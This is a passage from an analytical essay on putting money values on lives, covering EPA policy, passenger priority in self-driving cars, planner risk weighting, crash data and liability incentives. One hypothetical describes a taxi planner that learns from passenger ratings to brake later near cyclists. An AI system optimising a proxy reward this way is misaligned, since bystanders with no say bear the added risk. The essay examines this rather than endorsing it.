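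Pearce's side was right that the figures described what people in poor countries could and would pay to reduce their own risks. But rich countries had produced most of the emissions, so they were imposing a risk on Bangladeshis, not offering to sell them protection from it. A farmer who earns $500 a year cannot pay $1,000 to remove a risk, but may well refuse $1,000 to accept one. Economists call the most a person would pay to remove a risk willingness to pay, and the least they would take to bear it willingness to accept. Only willingness to pay is limited by income. When one party imposes a risk on another, willingness to accept seems the better measure, and it could be far higher. It is also harder to measure, since people in surveys can name any sum.

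### Age and the manner of death

In 2002 the EPA published an alternative analysis of an air-pollution bill that valued people over 70 at 37 per cent less than younger people. Opponents called this the "senior death discount", and in May 2003 the EPA's head, Christine Todd Whitman, said the agency would stop using it. That September the White House budget office issued guidance, Circular A-4, which says that VSLs should not vary by age. The same guidance also recommends that agencies consider showing their results in life-years, as the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* points out.

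Counting life-years can again make older people's lives count for less. The health department divides its $14.1 million value of a life by the 23.1 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, with future years discounted at 3 per cent a year, to get $611,000 per year of life. Someone with ten discounted years left would then count for about $6.1 million, less than half as much as the 40-year-old. A system that used this measure would favour the young even if nobody had told it to weight lives by age.

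Regulators have also tried adjusting for children. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in April 2024 to value children's lives at twice the adult rate, then withdrew the policy on 24 February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026). The higher rate had some basis in what people want, since many parents would pay more to protect a child than to protect themselves, but it made the commission an exception among federal agencies.

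People may also pay more to avoid some kinds of death than others. Cancer often involves a long illness and a lot of dread, and the EPA concluded in a 2010 paper that there was enough evidence to value cancer risks more highly than accidental ones. The agency still recommends the same central figure for every death.

### The EPA stops counting in dollars

A government can also change the result of an analysis by keeping its VSL the same but not applying it. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, two of the deadliest air pollutants. It announced this in an economic analysis of a rule on new gas turbines, EPA (2026), and said it would keep reporting emissions in tons until it was confident enough in its models. Its guidance page still recommended the $7.4 million VSL.

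In its turbine analysis, the agency estimates that the rule will save industry between $33.8 million and $87.0 million over the period it covers, mainly because some operators can use turbines that burn less fuel. Those turbines emit more nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants, while stricter limits on other turbines reduce emissions. Overall, the agency expects slightly more pollution in the first year and slightly less by 2032. It does not put a dollar value on these changes, so they can't be subtracted from the savings. A 2024 analysis of tighter limits had estimated the benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*.

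The EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It had often used an average health benefit for each ton of pollution cut, although a ton released near a city does more harm than one released in a desert. It also considered the effects of low concentrations especially uncertain.

These weaknesses are real, but they are poor reasons for leaving the number out. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) replies that the agency had published ranges as well as single estimates for decades, and that panels of outside scientists had repeatedly supported its methods. It also points out that costs are uncertain, yet the EPA still gives them in dollars. Hubbell used to lead the agency's work on these estimates, so he is defending his own record. But anyone can check the point about costs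 in the turbine analysis, which spends one short paragraph on their uncertainty and still uses them.

The amounts at stake in other rules are much larger. When the EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it expected to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and produce up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. At about $10 million each, those deaths come to $45 billion, so the VSL must account for most of the benefit. Viscusi, who helped develop the government's approach in the 1980s, told Planet Detroit that the change would have "a devastating impact on environmental regulations". The agency told Gizmodo that it still considers the health effects of both pollutants (*EPA Will No Longer Factor Health Costs Into Rules*).

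An official can at least read the paragraphs about asthma and heart disease and give them some weight. Software that adds up dollars will leave out any harm without a dollar figure, unless its designer has provided another way to include it.

The decision had a smaller precedent in 2004, when the EPA's air office began using a VSL about 11 per cent below the agency's official one. According to EPA (2024), an appendix to the agency's economic guidelines, officials took $1 million from the low end of one review and $10 million from the high end of another. The figure they used, $5.5 million, is halfway between the two. They never sent it for scientific peer review, and the agency later went back to the old value.

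### What governments pay in practice

Even a government with a single official VSL can spend very different amounts to save a life. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 measures in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

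At those medians, the money that buys one extra year of life through toxin control would buy about 147 through medicine. The comparison is a little unfair to pollution rules, which often prevent illness and environmental damage as well as deaths. The list also includes measures that governments considered but never adopted, so it isn't a record of actual spending. But people's preferences can't easily explain differences this large. Moving money from the least cost-effective measures to the most cost-effective would save more lives at no extra cost, which is a strong practical reason for using the same value of life everywhere.

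### A software fix in two cities

Suppose a company runs delivery robots in two cities, and people in the second earn half as much as people in the first. The robots sometimes hit pedestrians. A second AI model could check each movement before the robot makes it, but the extra computing would cost $7 million per death it is expected to prevent. If the company uses a uniform VSL of $10 million, it adds the check in both cities. If it uses a VSL that rises in proportion to income, the value is $10 million in the first city and $5 million in the second, so it adds the check only in the first.

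The result depends on details that few pedestrians would hear about. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1, the VSL in the poorer city is about $7.1 million and the fix just passes, but with 0.7 it is about $6.2 million and the fix fails. Both elasticities are within the range that Viscusi and Masterman found for the United States. The result also depends on what the money buys. Computing costs much the same everywhere, but if the fix relied on local workers who earned half as much, it might cost only $3.5 million per life in the poorer city and would pass easily. If nearly all the money went on writing the software, the company could copy it to the poorer city for almost nothing once the other had it.

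The best argument for the lower value applies when people in the poorer city pay for their own protection. If 10,000 of them each face a 1-in-10,000 risk and would pay up to $500 to remove it, but the fix would add $700 to what each spends on deliveries, they might prefer to keep the money for rent or a doctor. A company that insisted on a $10 million VSL out of respect for their lives would make the fix anyway and leave each of them $200 worse off by their own judgement.

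The argument is much weaker for bystanders. A pedestrian who never orders anything gets the protection without paying the $700, so the company has no reason to consider what that pedestrian could afford. If it skips the fix, its customers or shareholders get the savings and the pedestrian keeps the risk. People in the poorer city may also be willing to pay less only because they have less money. Giving up $500 could be as hard for one of them as giving up $1,000 is for someone in the richer city, and an analyst who corrected for this would value both lives at $10 million again.

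A single figure also has problems, because somebody has to choose it. The American VSL would justify safety measures in India costing dozens of times the income-based value there, and an Indian health ministry could probably save far more people by spending the same money on clinics and vaccines. This is a serious objection for a government, which can move money between programmes, but a weaker one for a robot company, which is unlikely to spend the savings on public health. The company also can't always find a suitable official figure to copy. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British guide to judging public spending, defines social value as the value a proposal brings to UK residents, which leaves out most of the people an AI product sold worldwide might hurt.

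So an income-based value is reasonable when customers decide how much to spend on their own safety, and a common value is better when a company or regulator decides for people who have no say. Neither is much help when a machine has to choose between two people's risks, because economists designed the VSL to compare small risks with money, and this choice involves no money. In the earlier example of the car and the cyclist, weights in proportion to income would move the car towards the cyclist if the passenger earned three times as much, even though more people would die in total.

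## Would a self-driving car put its passengers first?

Carmakers have a commercial reason to give extra weight to their passengers' safety, since passengers, unlike cyclists, pay for the car. How strong that reason is depends on what buyers want, and researchers began asking people about this before driverless cars were on sale.

### What buyers say they want

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. In one survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another group, only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian.

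People answered differently when they thought about their own car. Those who imagined riding with a relative rated their likelihood of buying a car programmed to minimise casualties at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. Another group divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave a median of 50 points to the program that would kill its passenger to save ten people when choosing for other people's cars, but 33 when choosing for their own.

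As with the arms race in heavy vehicles, everyone might be safer if all cars minimised casualties, but each buyer would still prefer a car that put its own passengers first. A government could forbid such cars, but participants disliked that idea too. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without a rule requiring it to minimise casualties, and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevented if it led people to keep driving themselves.

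These answers came from people who were each paid 25 cents and asked to imagine a product that was not on sale, in situations where someone was certain to die. They show that prioritising passengers has some appeal, but not how much anyone would pay for it. Liu and Liu, whose work Mayer, Bell and Buchner cite, provide more direct evidence about willingness to pay. Their participants were more willing to pay extra for a self-driving car that protected its passengers than for one that minimised casualties.

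People outside the car also have an interest in how it behaves. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports four German experiments with 1,390 participants, who were randomly assigned to imagine being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Each participant then saw sketches of a car that could not stop in time, and had 15 seconds to choose whether it would kill the people inside it or those on the road.

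"Pedestrians" were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger and "passengers" the least, but their views overlapped. In one experiment, most "passengers" would have sacrificed the passenger to save two or more pedestrians. When the researchers put several people in the car and one on the road, even the "pedestrians" became more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian. A fifth experiment hid individual answers from the researchers to check whether people were only pretending to be selfless, and found no sign that they were.

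*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019) reports the same effect of viewpoint in seven studies with more than ten thousand decisions. A company that surveys only its customers will therefore probably find more support for passenger priority than a city that surveys pedestrians, even if both survey the same people on different days.

The Moral Machine, an online game with millions of players from more than 200 countries, varied both how many people would die and who they were. Players strongly preferred to save more lives, and they also tended to spare people of higher social status, for example by choosing an executive over a homeless person. This is troubling if companies use public opinion to decide how much weight a car gives each person's life, because status usually goes with money. But the result isn't good evidence that people want cars to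 protect the rich, because players had to choose one group or the other and couldn't answer that status should not matter.

### What Mercedes said

In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, the Mercedes-Benz manager responsible for driver assistance systems, told a motoring journalist that if a car could be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car". *Save the driver, says Benz* (Taylor, 2016), which published the interview, reported that Mercedes would program its future self-driving cars this way. Daimler, which then owned Mercedes, later said that it had made no decision in favour of passengers and that neither programmers nor machines had any right to weigh one life against another.

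Von Hugo argued that a self-driving car should save its passengers because it has more information about them than about pedestrians. If it sacrificed them to spare some pedestrians, those pedestrians might die anyway in the confusion that followed. His argument was based on this difference in certainty, not on who had paid.

This argument is reasonable when the car is certain to save its passengers and has only a slim chance of saving anyone else, but it's a poor argument for giving passengers priority in general. A planner can allow for uncertainty by multiplying each possible harm by its probability. If it then gives passengers extra weight because other people's fates are uncertain, it counts the same uncertainty twice.

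Von Hugo also said that 99 per cent of the company's engineering work went into preventing such situations. That is probably the more important point, because a car that brakes early enough doesn't have to choose whom to protect. But braking early, keeping a safe distance and moving over also affect some people differently from others, and a car does these things on every trip.

### How a car weighs risks in ordinary driving

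The planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. It predicts how nearby road users might move and uses its cost function to score the paths the car could take. The car follows the start of the lowest-scoring path, and then the planner repeats the process with new information.

Suppose the planner is comparing two ways of passing a cyclist. The table gives each person's chance of injury in millionths.

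| Manoeuvre | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Score with equal weights | Score if the passenger counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| B: leave more room | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

If the car weighs the passenger's and the cyclist's risk equally, it chooses B. Choosing A would lower the passenger's risk by 1 but raise the cyclist's by 3, increasing total risk from 4 to 6. The car will therefore choose A only if it gives the passenger's risk more than three times the weight of the cyclist's.

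If a fleet passed cyclists this way ten million times a year, manoeuvre A would injure about 10 passengers and 50 cyclists, and manoeuvre B about 20 of each.

A cost function also includes things other than injury, such as delay, harsh braking and straying from the lane. A company could therefore sell passengers an advantage that endangers a cyclist without ranking people. Suppose that overtaking now would add 2 millionths to a cyclist's risk, and that the planner counts the delay from waiting as equivalent to 1 millionth, so the car waits. If the passenger has bought a faster ride that triples the weight on delay, the delay now counts as 3 millionths and the car overtakes, putting the cyclist in more danger even though the weight on the cyclist's safety hasn't changed.

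In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts about a similar case. A passenger will be late for an important meeting unless the car keeps up its speed. The car is behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. It may not cross the double yellow lines into the other lane, which is empty for the moment.

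The experts consistently put safety first and accepted that a car might sometimes break a traffic rule. But that principle leaves open whose safety comes first. Crossing the lines would give the cyclist more room but expose the passenger to any oncoming traffic. Squeezing past inside the lane would keep the passenger clear of oncoming traffic but leave the cyclist less room. Waiting would be safest for both, but the passenger would be late.

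Speeding could also put passengers ahead of people outside the car. In October 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three video links, and the file lists no crashes or injuries. If the allegation is true, passengers save a little time while children near the road face more danger, though the cars might simply be failing to recognise the signs.

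### A planner that counts other people's risk

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, tested what happens when a planner changes whose risk it counts. They define risk as the expected severity of a collision, which combines its likelihood and its severity. The risk can differ between the two parties to the same crash. When one car hits another in the driver's door, the people in the car that was hit usually suffer more harm. The parties may also have different information. A self-driving car can see a vehicle it is overtaking, but that vehicle's driver may not see the car in the blind spot and could move into its path.

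They built three versions of the planner:

- The egoistic version counted only the risk to the self-driving car.
- The altruistic version counted only the risk to other road users, including the risk that they would fail to predict what the car was about to do.
- The collective version took the average of the two.

All three also tried to keep to the car's route and intended speed.

The researchers ran these planners through 683 simulated scenarios. Of these, 618 were designed by hand (547 at T-junctions and 71 with merging traffic), and 65 used recorded traffic from an American highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the other two, to vary how well other road users could predict the car.

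In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle reached the junction, while the other two versions stopped and let the vehicle pass. But in a merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, and slowed to wait for a larger gap when they could not.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. These percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. But on the study's measures of total risk, which count both sides equally, the collective planner did at least as well as the egoistic one at every level of predictability.

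The altruistic planner had the worst total. It put the car in much more danger than the collective planner did, but didn't consistently make other people much safer. Ignoring passengers' safety is therefore not a remedy for a planner that considers only its passengers.

Passengers lost little time under the collective planner. At the T-junctions, the collective car covered 0.6 to 1.2 per cent less distance on average than the egoistic car in the same scenarios, while the altruistic car covered up to 11 per cent less. In merging traffic, the collective car went slightly further than the egoistic car, except when others found it hard to predict.

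All of these risks are simulated, and the other vehicles followed fixed paths whatever the self-driving car did. Real drivers brake, swerve or sound the horn, so they might have avoided some of the danger the egoistic planner created. They might also learn to push in front of a car that always gave way. The researchers set the levels of predictability by hand because there are hardly any good models yet of how other people see a self-driving car.

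The paper uses a cyclist to illustrate the idea, but the other road users in its simulations were vehicles. A cyclist has no bodywork or airbags, so counting only the car's risk would probably leave out more of the harm than it did in the simulations. The results are good evidence that a car drives differently depending on whose risk it counts, but the percentages may be quite different on a street full of bicycles.

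### Passenger priority that nobody intended

The egoistic planner in this experiment was not an unusually selfish design. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, most published planners either count risk only from the car's side or assume that a collision is equally risky for everyone involved. They make this criticism even of a planner that Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp published in 2023 and had designed to distribute risk fairly.

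In the cyclist example, a planner that counts only the passenger's risk chooses A, because 1 is less than 2. A planner that assumes the cyclist's risk equals the passenger's appears impartial, and its programmer may have given both people the same weight, but it makes the same mistake. It scores A as 1 plus 1, or 2, and B as 2 plus 2, or 4, so it also chooses A.

A planner trained to imitate human drivers could acquire a preference for its passengers by copying drivers' habit of edging away from lorries, even when this takes them closer to cyclists. It might also copy drivers' consideration for others. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite research in which people accepted some risk to themselves to benefit other road users, so learning from people needn't make a car favour its passengers.

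Feedback from customers is more likely to favour passengers. Suppose a taxi company asks passengers for a rating after each ride and trains its planner to earn higher ones. Passengers may give low ratings for sudden braking, but a cyclist who benefited from the braking gives no rating. Over many rides, the planner could learn to brake later and more gently around cyclists, even though nobody at the company had decided that cyclists mattered less.

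Collision records can be one-sided too. A car's sensors will record a bump to its own bodywork, but may miss a cyclist who swerves to avoid the car and falls after it has passed. A planner that learns to avoid recorded collisions could then treat close passes as harmless.

### What the crash records show

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, publishes the most useful data on how self-driving cars affect different road users. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas with nobody at the wheel. They had been in 7 pedestrian crashes that caused an injury. Average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 93. For cyclists the figures were 9 and 65, and for motorcyclists 8 and 43.

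Injury crashes fell by 93 per cent for pedestrians, 86 per cent for cyclists and 82 per cent for motorcyclists, compared with 82 per cent overall. People outside vehicles therefore seem to have gained at least as much as everyone else. The counts are too small to show whether pedestrians really gained more than cyclists.

An independent study gives some support to the company's overall result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The institute did not give separate figures for pedestrians or cyclists. It could not calculate rates for other companies, because only Waymo disclosed how far its cars had driven without a human driver.

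In Waymo's airbag figures, the safety benefit looks less evenly shared between its passengers and people in other vehicles. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car were about 95 per cent rarer than for human drivers, while crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 82 per cent rarer. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives the rate of crashes in which airbags went off only in another vehicle. That rate was about 0.24 per million miles for Waymo and 0.55 for human drivers, a difference of 56 per cent.

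That difference could come from a planner that favours its passengers, but it more likely comes from other drivers' mistakes. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the institute's announcement, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human-driven cars did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. In a rear-end crash, airbags are more likely to go off in the vehicle behind. Rear-end crashes made up 34 of the 79 Waymo crashes in which any airbag went off.

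None of these figures can show how a planner divides risk between the people in a single encounter. Federal crash reports give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt, so researchers can't use them to calculate separate injury rates for passengers and cyclists. Waymo's comparison also leaves out incidents in which nothing touched its car, such as a cyclist hitting the kerb to avoid a close pass. Police records generally leave out such incidents for human drivers too.

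Human drivers are also an easy standard to beat. Suppose an average driver passing the cyclist in the earlier example would expose each person to a risk of 10 in a million. Manoeuvre A, which exposes the passenger to a risk of 1 in a million and the cyclist to 5, is much safer for both. It passes the non-payer test when compared with a human driver, but it still puts the cyclist in two and a half times as much danger as manoeuvre B would. So crash totals can show that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver without showing whether it favours its passengers.

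The crash data suggest that impartiality would add little to passengers' risk. If a self-driving car cuts a passenger's risk from 100 to 18, an increase of 8.7 per cent raises it only to about 20. This combines a real reduction in crashes with a simulated increase in risk, so it is only a rough illustration. Still, it weakens the fear that a rule against passenger priority would keep people out of self-driving cars. Bonnefon and colleagues asked people about a car that would kill them to save others, but in ordinary traffic impartiality would mostly mean waiting at junctions and giving cyclists more room.

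### People the car does not notice

A planner can give a cyclist full weight only if the car has detected the cyclist. Researchers at King's College London and Peking University reported in 2023 that eight pedestrian-detection systems missed children considerably more often than adults. They tested the systems on photographs, whereas driverless taxis combine cameras with other sensors and track people over time. The size of that gap is therefore weak evidence about any car now on the road. But a similar gap would leave some people less safe even if the planner gave everyone the same weight.

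Bicycle and car companies have promoted beacons that broadcast a cyclist's position to nearby vehicles. A beacon could help a car detect a cyclist hidden behind a parked van, which a better camera could not do. It would also let bystanders pay for protection from other people's cars.

Beacons could make cyclists without them less safe if carmakers responded by spending less on cameras. Suppose a car fails to notice 1 per cent of cyclists in time, and a beacon reduces this to 0.1 per cent. If nothing else changes, cyclists who carry beacons are safer and the rest are no worse off. But suppose half of all cyclists buy beacons and the company then spends less on its cameras, so that the car misses 1.5 per cent of cyclists without one. The car now misses 0.8 per cent of cyclists overall, so the company can truthfully report an improvement, even though the car is 50 per cent more likely than before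 to miss a cyclist without a beacon.

A regulator could prevent this by testing cars with every beacon switched off and holding them to the same standard as before. Cities could also give beacons away, but children on foot, visitors and people with flat batteries would still depend on the cameras.

### Passenger priority as a product

Neither the Mercedes interview nor Waymo's crash data is an example of a company selling a passenger-priority setting. The interview was about how Mercedes would program all its self-driving cars, not about an option that customers could add. Waymo sells rides, and its data compare its fleet with human drivers. They don't compare customers who paid different prices.

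Such a setting would not be hard to add to a planner that already estimated everyone's risk. The simulated car in Tolksdorf and colleagues' experiment had a selector that switched it between egoistic, altruistic and collective planning. A carmaker could put a similar selector in its software and charge for one of the settings.

Advertising this protection would be harder, because a promise to protect customers at cyclists' expense would give injured cyclists useful evidence and might offend many customers. Bonnefon and colleagues also asked whether a buyer who knowingly chose one version of a car's moral programming would share the blame for the harm it caused. A company could avoid much of this embarrassment by selling a quicker or smoother ride instead. Customers might then pay for a faster car without knowing that it saved time by passing closer to cyclists.

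## Can liability and insurance make some victims cheaper to harm than others?

A company that never sells passenger priority may still have a financial reason to protect some people more than others, because the compensation it owes after a crash depends partly on who was hurt. A banker's family can usually claim more than a cleaner's. If a car's software weighs the cost of an accident against the cost of avoiding it, that difference in compensation could affect how cautiously the car drives.

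### How courts calculate damages

American courts try to put injured people in the position they would have been in without the injury, as far as money can. As Ellen Bublick explains in a 2017 review on the legal scholarship website Jotwell, awards cover past expenses, lost earning capacity, future medical costs, and pain and suffering. To estimate future losses, economists who testify in court start from government tables of life expectancy, years in work and average wages.

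Suppose a self-driving car kills a banker who earned $200,000 a year and a cleaner who earned $40,000, each with 25 working years left. Ignoring wage growth, interest and what each would have spent on themselves, the lost earnings are $5 million and $1 million. If each family also receives $1 million for other losses, the awards come to $6 million and $2 million.

The gap is proportionally smaller when a victim survives with severe injuries. If neither the banker nor the cleaner could work again and each needed $150,000 of care a year for 40 years, the care would add $6 million to each award. The banker would receive $12 million and the cleaner $8 million, so the banker's award would be 1.5 times the cleaner's instead of three times. But the company would pay four times as much for disabling the cleaner as for killing them.

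### Two streets and a detour

In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand wrote a rule for deciding when someone has been careless. It compares the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). A person who skips the precaution is negligent if

*B < P × L*

A company can similarly calculate its own expected liability, which is the chance of causing a harm multiplied by what it would have to pay for it. Suppose a self-driving delivery van has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian each time it uses either of two streets. People on the first street earn about as much as the banker, and people on the second about as much as the cleaner. The van can avoid either street by taking an empty road, which costs $4 in extra time and fuel.

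On the first street, the expected liability is $6 a trip, so the $4 detour saves the company $2. On the second, it is $2 a trip, so the detour would lose the company $2. Over a million trips on each route, the company would spend $4 million on detours to prevent one death on the first street, but would accept one death on the second.

Hand's formula is supposed to include the whole loss to society, but the company counts only what it expects to pay. The US transport department values preventing one death at $14.2 million, no matter whose. By that standard, the detour is worth $14.20 a trip on both streets.

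Requiring the same care everywhere might not solve the problem. Even if a court found the company negligent for skipping the detour on the second street, the company would still owe only $2 million for a death there, so breaking the rule and paying damages would cost less than following it.

The incentive is worse if the detour from the first street runs through the second. The detour then prevents no deaths, but it lowers the company's expected liability from $6 to $2. The company would gain from any such detour that costs less than $4, and people on the second street would bear the risk. This is harm shifting, even though nobody on the first street has paid for protection.

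### Would companies program for liability?

In *Amoral Machines*, Casey (2017) argues that companies trying to maximise profit will design robots that "will not maximize morality, but minimize liability". He compares them to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares nothing for ethics but wants to avoid paying damages or going to jail.

In Casey's example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road in front of a self-driving car. The car can hit them, or swerve and overturn with its passenger inside. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its car causes even if it was not at fault, so the car swerves because one payout is cheaper than five. Under contributory negligence, victims who were partly to blame receive nothing. The company would owe the teenagers nothing but would have to compensate the passenger, so the car hits the teenagers.

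Most American states now reduce an award in proportion to the victim's share of the blame, though many deny it if that share is large. If a court put 40 per cent of the blame on the teenagers, the company would owe 60 per cent of five awards. That equals three full awards, so the car would swerve.

Casey's example assumes the same award for every victim, but differences in earnings could reverse the result. If the award were $12 million for the passenger and $2 million for each of the five teenagers, hitting the teenagers would cost $10 million and swerving would cost $12 million. Even under strict liability, it would then be cheaper to save one high earner than five teenagers.

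Casey's real-world evidence is that Tesla tied Autopilot's speed closely to the legal limit instead of trying to work out the safest speed for each road. This fits his theory, but a company might follow speed limits for many other reasons, and the example doesn't show that any company takes less care where awards are lower. The petition about Tesla's taxis in school zones also alleges that they don't always keep to the limit.

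### Race, sex and the price of a child's future

Some government tables separate people by race and sex. One gives a white girl born in 2014 a life expectancy of 81.2 years and a Black boy 72.5. Courts rely on tables most heavily for children, who have no earnings record. Avraham and Yuracko argue in *Torts and Discrimination* (2017) that using race- and sex-specific tables in court gives companies a reason to direct risk at particular groups.

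An earlier draft, *Is Race- and Sex-Based Targeting Efficient?* (Avraham, 2015), describes a hypothetical bus company that serves private schools. The company could pay less compensation, without preventing any accidents, by sending its safest buses and best drivers to white boys' schools and its worst to Black girls' schools. In another example, a delivery company drives more slowly in white neighbourhoods, where a crash would cost it more. To save time, it also sends more of its vans through Black neighbourhoods, where they can go faster.

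The tables don't always disadvantage the same group. Women tend to earn less than men, but their longer life expectancy raises their damages for future medical care and pain. Avraham acknowledges that a company whose products cause injuries needing lifelong treatment might therefore pay more for harming women than for harming men.

Banning race-based tables would help Black children whose awards depend on them, but it would not change the calculation for the two streets, which used only income. In a later article, *Valuing Black Lives*, Yuracko and Avraham attack the tables on constitutional grounds but do not challenge the idea that damages should depend on earning potential.

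Another legal scholar, Hylton (2015), in *Tort Damages and Discrimination*, doubts that unequal damages show a failing in the Hand formula. The formula would treat the two streets equally if courts put the same value on every death. In a comment on Hylton's post, Avraham adds that attracting traffic can benefit a poor neighbourhood, for instance if drivers stop at its shops, though a van with nobody in it is unlikely to bring those shops any customers.

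### Does any of this happen?

Differences in compensation costs could more plausibly affect decisions a company makes in advance, such as where to send its oldest vehicles, than a car's behaviour in the last second before a crash. A car can't detect a stranger's income with its cameras, but a company planning routes can use census figures to find out which streets are rich without identifying anyone. It could also train a route planner on its past compensation costs, and the planner might learn to favour streets with cheap claims even if no programmer mentioned income.

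Most injury claims settle before trial, but settlements probably preserve much of the difference, since both sides bargain with a likely court award in mind. Juries don't reliably remove it either. Cardi, Hans and Parks found in *Do Black Injuries Matter?* (2020) that Black plaintiffs received lower awards than white plaintiffs with the same injuries. Avraham cites a RAND study of 9,000 Chicago-area trials from 1959 to 1979, which found that Black plaintiffs received about three-quarters as much as comparable white plaintiffs, but cautions that the evidence on race is limited and mixed.

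Some victims may never reach a settlement. Most states limit damages for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases, and a retired person has no lost wages to claim. If the limit is $250,000, a lawyer who takes a third of the award can earn at most about $83,000 from pain and suffering, for a case that may need several expert witnesses. If no lawyer will take such cases, an AI health service could harm retired patients at almost no legal cost.

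Punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct, could counteract this. Suppose a family on the second street has a 1-in-10 chance of finding documents that show why the van used their street, and a jury would then add $30 million. This raises the company's expected payout for a death from $2 million to $5 million, or $5 a trip, so the $4 detour becomes worthwhile. Punitive damages deter the company only if somebody can find out why the van used that street, which is harder when a system has learned its routes from data.

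A company's reputation can matter before anyone sues. Daimler took only days to disown the Mercedes manager's remarks about saving passengers, though it had no such car on sale. But an interview is easier to turn into a headline than a slight difference in how many vans use each street. Casey mentions publicity and insurance in a footnote, but says that robots that took them into account would be no more ethical, only more "nuanced". He may be right about the motive, but a pedestrian on the second street would still be safer if bad publicity made the company take the detour.

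Nobody has yet caught a company doing this. Avraham points to worse hospital care for minorities, pollution in poor areas and landlords' failure to remove lead paint, all of which fit the theory, but admits that no leaked memo shows companies making the calculation. Other explanations include cheap land near factories and housing discrimination that left Black families with few other places to live. Bublick agrees that courts should stop using the tables, but thought that Avraham and Yuracko had not fully developed their evidence. The incentive is real, but its effect on behaviour is unproven, and Casey's essay does not measure it.

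### What insurance changes

As with other precautions, insurance gives the company less reason to take the detour unless doing so lowers its premium. But if the insurer charges more for vans that cause expensive crashes, the company again has a financial reason to treat the two streets differently.

Insurers can also pay for prevention, as they do with wildfire crews. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that stops an agent from deleting a customer's records or sending out dangerous advice protects people who have never heard of the policy. But it has the most reason to look for the mistakes that would cost it the most, and those may not be the ones that would hurt the most people.

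The victim's own insurance also affects how much a deployer pays for harming them. If a delivery robot breaks someone's hip, a health insurer may pay the hospital and then try to recover the money from the robot's deployer, which insurers have the lawyers to do and do routinely. An uninsured victim may put off treatment, which leaves smaller bills to claim for, and may accept a low early offer because the rent is due. Insurance can therefore make a person more expensive to harm, but it can also have the opposite effect if they decide suing isn't worth the trouble because their bills are already paid.

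### Insurers start to exclude AI

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they often covered the harm it caused by default. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026) in *Arising Out of AI?*. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance, the policy a business relies on when it injures a customer or passer-by.

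The broadest clause, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. That definition clearly includes a chatbot, but lawyers could dispute whether it includes a robot that responds by moving its arm.

In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) describes a builder who uses AI for only one estimate or design decision on a job. If that decision contributes to an injury, the builder may have no insurance cover for the claim.

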